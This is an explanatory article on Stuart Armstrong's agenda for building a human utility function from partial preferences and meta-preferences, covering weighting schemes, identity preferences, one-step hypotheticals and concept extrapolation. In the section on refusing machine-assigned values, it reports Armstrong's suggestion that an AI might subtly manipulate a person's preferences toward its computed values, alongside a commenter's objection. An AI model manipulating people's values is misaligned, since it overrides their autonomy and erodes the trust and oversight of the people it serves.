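If each endorses the other at +1 instead, the two orders give 10 and 16, or 16 and 6, and the averages are 13 and 11. The first now outweighs an independent value with a weight of 12 that used to outweigh it. The effect grows rapidly with more values. If ten values each start with a weight of 1 and fully endorse one another, their weights double at each place in the order, from 1 to 512. Each value averages about 102 across all the orders, which is above the maximum of 100 on Armstrong's scale for the original weights.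 A set of weakly held slogans that all support one another could therefore outweigh almost anything else the person cares about, which seems a serious flaw in a method meant to prevent a few preferences from dominating.

A commenter proposed arranging values in levels, with each level judging only the level below, and taking the limit as the number of levels grows. With the same floor at zero, two opposed values with weights of 10 and 6 would settle at 10 and 0. If the opposed values had equal weights, both weights would keep switching between full and zero. The weights of two values that fully endorsed each other would grow without limit.

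The 2019 agenda avoids these loops by ranking meta-preferences and letting each refer only to those below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the process as working from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level. A fixed starting method combines the highest meta-preferences, even if they conflict with that method, so the process can always start. The ranking also stops a preference from changing its own weight. Without it, a preference for a simple moral system could strengthen itself, because that preference is itself simple.

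Armstrong allows meta-preferences about how the synthesis treats its inputs, such as "simple preferences should get extra weight", but not about the final form of U_H, such as "U_H should be simple". He acknowledges that preferences that refer to themselves, or to each other in a circle, are still a problem. Ranking the two opposed values above does not solve it. The weights are 10 and 0 if the stronger value ranks higher, and 4 and 6 if the weaker one does. The 2018 method averages these two results, while the 2019 method requires some reason to choose between them.

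### Refusing values assigned by a machine

Many people would reject any account of their values simply because a machine had produced it. Armstrong expressed this objection as a value with the content "the procedure computes my values incorrectly". He thought the AI might as well ignore the objection if the person would object equally to every result. If they would object more to some results, the AI could weigh the strength of the objection against their other values.

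The 2019 agenda suggests involving people in constructing U_H so that they are more likely to accept it. The AI could produce a first version and refine it with them. Armstrong added that, if the designers were confident that U_H was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a commenter asked why, he answered that people would otherwise insist on a slightly different set of values just to contradict the machine.

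The commenter would rather let people change U_H and learn from experience that being capricious does not serve them well. If people discovered the manipulation, they might rebel more and trust the AI less. This objection is convincing, especially since the procedure is otherwise carefully designed to prevent the AI from influencing the preferences it collects. Armstrong expected a person's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting that person to want U_H.

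His 2018 post describes another reason the AI could have to manipulate someone. Suppose one of a person's values is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, so the AI sets it at 5. The person will later disagree with the AI either way. If they also want their values to match the ones the AI pursues, the AI can satisfy that wish by pushing them towards 5.

### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong classifies the urge to reject a machine's answer as an identity preference, which is a preference about who a person is or what they do themselves. Another example is wanting to understand black holes personally, as opposed to wanting some human to understand them. Some identity preferences concern how a person achieves something, such as wanting to win a game through a clever move rather than just wanting to win.

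Armstrong considers identity preferences more fragile than preferences about the world, so he treats them separately. He told the Future of Life Institute that the default combines identity preferences more smoothly, so that the person does not lose too much of any one of them. The agenda also cites a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand more and more of their thinking to automated systems until nothing of them remains, though their preferences about the world might still be satisfied.

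Armstrong is content to add his concerns about poverty and human extinction, even if the best plan then addresses only one of them. But he would complain if an AI's plan meant that he never read another book or was never generous again. For such preferences he suggests a smooth minimum, a combination governed mainly by the lowest score. With equal weights, his formula for a generosity score G and a reading score R is:

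(G × e^−G + R × e^−R) / (e^−G + e^−R)

Scores of 10 and 0 have the same sum as scores of 5 and 5, but the smooth minimum is about 0.0005 for the first pair and 5 for the second, so it strongly favours balance. However, it can also fall when one score rises. If someone never reads, raising their generosity score from 1 to 10 lowers the result from 0.27 to about 0.0005. Another standard smooth minimum, −ln(e^−G + e^−R), avoids this because it rises whenever either score does.

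In the robot example, Armstrong adds a second robot that sorts objects in the same room. When asked in advance, the first robot says it does not care which of them does the sorting, so the AI should add their scores. When asked partway through, it gives priority to its own score until it has caught up with the other robot, and after that it doesn't mind which score rises. One function that fits these answers exactly is the minimum of the robot's own score and the average of both scores. Armstrong assumes the answers are less strict and uses a smoothed minimum.

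The AI must then decide whether to rely on the robot's advance answer or its later ones. Suppose the robot has a strong meta-preference for using its later answers but wrongly expects them to match the advance answer. The AI knows they will differ and uses the smoothed minimum.

A smooth minimum might also help with preferences about the world. In response to the population ethics example, a commenter imagined adding up a thousand weak preferences, each meant to score between 0 and 1. If a mistake in defining one of them let it reach a million in a world full of paperclips, the AI would make paperclips. Even without such a mistake, the AI might put nearly all its resources into one preference and satisfy a mild wish to preserve beetles by keeping a few in a small box. Armstrong agreed, and considered a smooth minimum better than a sum on this point. He still thought discarding preferences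 was a bad idea, and said keeping them was necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Min-max normalisation would also limit the damage from the paperclip mistake by scaling the faulty preference's whole range down to 1, but it would not prevent the beetle outcome. A smooth minimum is vulnerable to errors that keep one score far below the rest, because the AI would put almost all its effort into raising that score, however trivial the preference.

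In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that the AI should ideally learn the person's mental exchange rates, including how they change as each preference is better satisfied, rather than have designers choose between a sum and a smooth minimum in advance. A smooth minimum then describes someone for whom more of the same good soon adds very little. The AI would fit a general formula to these rates, smoothing out noise and respecting any limits set by meta-preferences. To learn the rates, it would have to infer what the person would want in situations very different from their present one.

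## Extending the result to unfamiliar situations and judging it

People form their preferences in ordinary life, but a powerful AI could create situations that nobody has lived through. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that people have no partial preferences about such situations, so their opinions depend on which familiar category comes to mind first. One of his examples is an elected leader who begins to act like an autocrat. Citizens may believe in resisting tyrants and in tolerating bad governments until the next election, and both beliefs apply to this leader.

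### Generalising a preference

Grouping similar preferences prevents an AI from treating each recorded comparison as a fact about a single evening, in which case it could match every comparison and still learn nothing useful. For example, a wish to see one film with one friend is grouped with other preferences about films and company, and together they indicate what the person likes to watch and with whom. The AI must then extend the result beyond typical cases. If virtual reality made a distant friend seem present, the AI would have to decide how much interaction counts as being with a friend.

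The AI groups preferences partly by their webs of connotations. A concept's web of connotations is the set of other concepts that normally go with it in human experience. The AI can also use meta-preferences to form groups. For example, someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what bias is, so the AI could separate that person's biases from their other preferences.

The web of connotations is most useful when a concept no longer applies clearly. A preference for "natural" products may mean little in a world with very different technology. But people who use the word often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply there. The AI also has to find out why someone holds the preference. Someone who objects only to the technique of genetic modification might accept selective breeding that gives the same result, while someone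 who distrusts this kind of optimisation would not.

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, the sorting robot eventually meets purple cubes and purple eggs, which are neither rubes nor bleggs. Armstrong describes three ways to extend its preferences:

- The robot ignores purple objects, which requires a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube.
- The robot treats a purple cube as a rube but gets a smaller reward for sorting it correctly.
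- The robot uses two more bins, one for purple cubes and one for purple eggs, as intermediate steps between rubes and bleggs.

All three agree about every ordinary rube and blegg, so more data about those objects can't settle the choice. That choice depends on how the machine-learning system extends concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron is harder to classify, because its colour is halfway between red and blue and its shape is roundish but has sharp edges. Armstrong's robot gives more weight to edges, so it classifies the object as closer to a rube, but another robot might classify it as closer to a blegg.

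Conscious happiness is a much harder case. Wei Dai doubted that machine learning could extend the concept to all possible worlds. He thought that people work out what they mean by "positive conscious experience" by doing philosophy, and that researchers who understood how people do this might be able to teach it to an AI. Armstrong had conceded the point about machine learning, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, symbol grounding, which connects the symbols in a person's mind to things in the world. He would test each proposed connection by its predictions. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly represents hunger but occurs only during sex, the proposed connection is wrong. This test works for hunger because researchers can observe whether someone eats. Moving the problem to an earlier step doesn't make it much easier for consciousness, because researchers have no comparable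 way to check whether an unfamiliar physical system is conscious.

### Averaging future opinions

The method in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* instead averages the views a person would form in hypothetical futures free of manipulation. Suppose the objection to liposuction would have a weight of 6 after the description that mentions laziness and 0 after the one that mentions efficiency. The average is 3 if the two futures are equally likely and 5.4 if the first is nine times as likely as the second. The result therefore depends on which futures the designers include and what probabilities they assign, which Armstrong left open.

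He also wanted this average to correct mistakes about what a person values. Someone may want to be slim only because they expect it to make them healthier or happier. The AI could consider how they would react to becoming slim without these benefits, or to getting them without becoming slim, and shift the weight accordingly. It would also give slimness less weight if it predicted that the person would soon give up dieting and accept their minor faults. This second adjustment seems harder to defend, because a resolution can be sincere even if the person is likely to break it.

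Some values rest on false beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that people may eat pigs but must not defile the human body with liposuction, because humans have souls and pigs do not. If they stopped believing in souls, they might decide that what matters is having a mind that can think and suffer, and stop eating pigs. They might instead accept all human enhancements, or keep both original conclusions and defend them as natural and traditional. The AI would have to estimate how the person would respond.

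### Staying close to the present person

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that some possible future version of himself is probably a Nazi, because enough pressure could change his preferences that far. Other versions are saints, and any rule for deciding which versions should count has to draw on his present standards. This is a good reason for the 2019 agenda to use one-step hypotheticals, which collect reactions before the person has changed much.

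In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong allows questions, emails and other short prompts, but each must be the first one within a short period, perhaps a week. The AI would estimate most of the reactions, since nobody could test a person on so many first questions. Armstrong calls the method a tentative first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A one-step question can raise something new, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but the method does not estimate what a more intelligent version of the person would answer.

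A person's answers to hypothetical questions will still vary with timing and wording. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines someone pricing a small violin, whose answer depends on the time of day and on whether the description includes the word "handmade". With unlimited hypothetical answers, the AI could look for patterns and use the person's meta-preferences to decide whether a liking for handmade things is genuine or a passing reaction. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It would have to learn from other purchases how time and wording affect this person's prices, then correct the single answer accordingly.

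One reader asked why the later answers should count as tainted, since people usually expect their opinions to improve with thought. The agenda allows for such improvement only to a limited extent. A person can have a preference such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", but the AI can act on it only if a short argument is enough. Otherwise, a preference for believing any long, convincing-sounding theory would remove the protection against manipulation. Armstrong was willing to average present preferences with those of "reasonable" future selves, if someone could define "reasonable".

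### Caution about strange situations

One-step hypotheticals can include questions about heaven, hell or conscious plants. Under the agenda, the designers give the answers less weight, even if the person feels completely certain, because the usual web of connotations may have broken down. For example, a conscious plant might not be a plant in the ordinary sense.

Armstrong also wants U_H to include a slight penalty for ambiguous situations that are morally distant from our own, meaning those in which familiar moral concepts break down. By this measure, the world of *Star Wars* is closer to us than ancient China. In his May 2019 post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he considers a race bred to want slavery. Once the race exists, he sees no point in freeing its members, but he would prefer that nobody create them and that non-conscious robots do the work instead. Other preferences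 can outweigh the penalty, as when a person is happy on reflection with changes in sexuality or gender that break up older concepts. Armstrong accepts that the penalty biases U_H towards the status quo.

A reader of the post gave a more general reason for the penalty. An AI that overestimates how good a strange world is may create that world, while one that underestimates it only misses an opportunity. Suppose a thousand strange worlds each have a true value of 0, and the AI's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking world will appear worth about 3.2 on average, and the AI will usually choose it over a familiar world worth 2. The reader thought an AI that properly tracked its uncertainty would not need a separate penalty, and Armstrong later agreed. The penalty remains useful if the AI underestimates its errors, which is most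 likely where it has little data.

The sorting robot faces a similar choice when strange objects, some of them alive, floating or glowing, start to arrive on the conveyor belt. It can press a button to stop them. If the robot cares only about clear cases of rubes and bleggs, the button is worthless, because it can ignore everything else. But if it gets partial credit for objects that resemble rubes and loses value when the belt carries one away, it might lose value by ignoring a strange object or by putting it in the wrong bin. If possible losses count for more than possible gains, pressing the button is worth something to the robot, though never more than the largest penalty for ignoring the objects. The robot's caution therefore depends on how the AI extended its concepts.

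### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later worked on this problem at the company Aligned AI under the name concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept or goal from the context that defines it to a more general one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment requires this ability. It calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when the world changes and the features or concepts in a model shift.

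In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gave examples from physics. The concept of energy had a fairly clear successor when relativity replaced Newtonian physics. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of heat.

Aligned AI published a test based on images of faces. In the training images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad", so a classifier could learn either the expression or the text. When it sees images in which the expression and text don't match, it should produce two candidates, one based on each. A similar problem affected agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which they win by reaching a coin at the far right. They learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

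Even simple images can have many candidate features. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of one zero above another and one "1" above another. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of the zeros would also work for classifying the pictures. New unlabeled images show which distinctions matter. If some have a zero above a "1", the classifier needs to separate the upper digit from the lower one. If others combine halves of different digits, it needs to separate the halves.

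Armstrong thought finding a good candidate was harder than choosing between candidates. If an AI trained on videos of happy people is unsure whether to produce more videos or make real people happy, he thought most of the problem is already solved. He described asking a human to choose as a stopgap for current systems. Another option is to add the logarithms of the candidates' scores, which discourages the AI from letting any score fall close to zero.

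This does not work if two candidates are exact opposites. The host, Daniel Filan, imagined an AI that considers two accounts of what someone wants. In one, the person always wants more money in the bank. In the other, they want more until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then want less. Armstrong would rule out the second using the meta-preferences in his 2019 agenda, because people do not want their values to reverse for no reason. He expected experiments to show how well concept extrapolation worked, and said that no theory guaranteed success or failure.

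In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Charlie Steiner argued that better machine learning would not automatically solve this problem. A system might predict answers to moral questions like those in its training data but fail on questions about a new kind of situation. He compared this to training a system to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary and then showing it 33. Giving better answers than the flawed people who supplied the data is a further task.

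Steiner also thought the AI had to describe the world at the right level of detail. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but an AI that had learned this wish as a description of human organs would try to prevent it. He expected an AI trained only for prediction to prefer such low-level descriptions. A commenter replied that any sufficiently advanced AI would need to generalise well, and suggested that it could produce several reasonable interpretations, find cases where they conflict and ask people about those. Steiner doubted that people's answers about unfamiliar situations would be reliable. Armstrong gives such answers less weight for the same reason.

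### Whether a rough version is good enough

The ideal U_H depends on millions of hypothetical judgements, so a real AI could only approximate it. Armstrong argues that even a poor approximation could lead to a world that scores highly under the ideal U_H. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes causes pain. People can easily see that this conflicts with most human preferences, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. Armstrong finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise but such an AI would miss.

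A commenter noted that the synthesis algorithm might be separate from the AI. If designers ran the algorithm first and gave the AI the resulting utility function, the AI's intelligence could not correct the algorithm's mistakes. Armstrong replied that he had in mind a smart AI approximating the ideal. The designers would give it grounded concepts, a definition of what they want and valid ways of approximating it. He admitted that more research was needed to show how to do this and whether the definition captures what people care about.

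His reply makes the argument more plausible but narrower. An AI has a reason to notice and correct an obvious mistake if it treats its current function as an estimate of U_H, but not if it simply maximises a finished function, even when it knows that people would be horrified.

Armstrong also expects small changes in the method to alter the outcome greatly without making it much worse. For example, an AI might give total and average utilitarianism equal weight, or split the weight 45 to 55. Each version might judge the other's preferred world to be very bad, but a person who is roughly undecided would see little difference in quality. If a small change did cause a disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had failed. He also thinks the size of the future makes compromise easier, because an AI with the energy of billions of galaxies could satisfy minor preferences with little of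 it. He most feared that the method would become a series of patches that ended only because he could think of no more problems.

### Checking the result

The synthesis has some built-in protection against disasters. If preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth somehow combined into a reason to kill everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would count against that outcome. U_H is meant to contain everything the person values, but Armstrong also wants checks from outside the synthesis because some concerns do not fit the format of partial preferences. One is the fear of a "siren world", which looks attractive but is terrible.

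Designers could test U_H against a few such concerns and run the synthesis in toy environments. They could also appoint a Last Judge, who inspects the outcome and can veto it. Armstrong warns them to notice when they are overriding the person's judgement with their own. These checks can reveal an unacceptable result but can't show that an acceptable one is correct, since there is no correct U_H to compare it with. This is why Armstrong speaks of constructing U_H rather than learning it.

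Reflective equilibrium would provide an internal test, since a person in that state approves of their own values. Armstrong objects that someone could move arbitrarily far from their original values before passing it. He also thinks that if many different minds reached the same simple equilibrium, the process would have discarded most of what they cared about. He suggests that when someone keeps trying to become more compassionate, each new version of them should also satisfy the original person's idea of compassion.

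Keeping the result close to the original person also preserves that person's faults. Armstrong's conditions for adequacy refer to the person's own values, so a bigot's U_H could meet them and still be disastrous for everyone else. He suggests removing wishes for others to suffer before combining different people's utility functions, but he is unsure where to draw the line between harmless cases, such as enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess, and harmful ones, such as wanting to drop someone into boiling acid. This step would not protect others from a powerful AI that serves only one person, because no utility functions would be combined.

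### Locking in values

Wei Dai worried that Armstrong's approach would fix people's values before they knew enough about ethics. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's preferences, and total hedonic utilitarianism is the true theory, Dai would consider it terrible for the synthesis to devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to that theory. Armstrong said he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but that moral realism had come to seem less coherent to him as he worked on the agenda.

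Dai also asked how the procedure would treat someone like William MacAskill, who wants to work out his values through philosophy. The AI might have to learn to do philosophy to follow that wish. Armstrong expected that MacAskill would find the result understandable but somewhat ad hoc, and Armstrong considered that adequate. Dai thought that without a race to build advanced AI, nobody would need to settle for this. That is a strong argument for waiting, but only if developers can coordinate.

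Armstrong worried about how people could keep improving morally under a fixed U_H. New facts could still change what they support. For example, someone might favour anarchism only if it makes humanity flourish, and then learn whether it does. The designers could also make a person's values gradually less selfish, but Armstrong thought this would feel like cheating because everyone would know the end result in advance. More open-ended change would mean giving up some of what the person wants now. He had no definition of moral improvement that fully distinguished it from random drift.

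### Armstrong's odds

In June 2019, Armstrong gave the whole route just over a 10% chance of working and put the odds that parts of it would be useful at 95%. He saw no large conceptual holes in the agenda at the time, but noted that the organisers of the original Dartmouth conference could have said the same about their plan to develop AI over a summer.

The higher figure is easier to justify because other methods can use parts of the theory without building a full U_H. For example, an AI that learns from what people say will go wrong when they have reasons to lie. Designers could list such exceptions, or explain to the AI that each is a gap between what people say and how they model the situation internally. Armstrong thinks the explanation would help it recognise new exceptions. Similarly, an AI designed to have little impact must know that a nuclear war matters and that turning on an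 orange light does not. People with very different values agree on this, so the AI needs only a small part of anyone's U_H.

A critic doubted that designers needed a theory of preferences, arguing that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want and would only need the motivation to provide it. Armstrong replied that such an AI could discover what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" is undefined without further assumptions.
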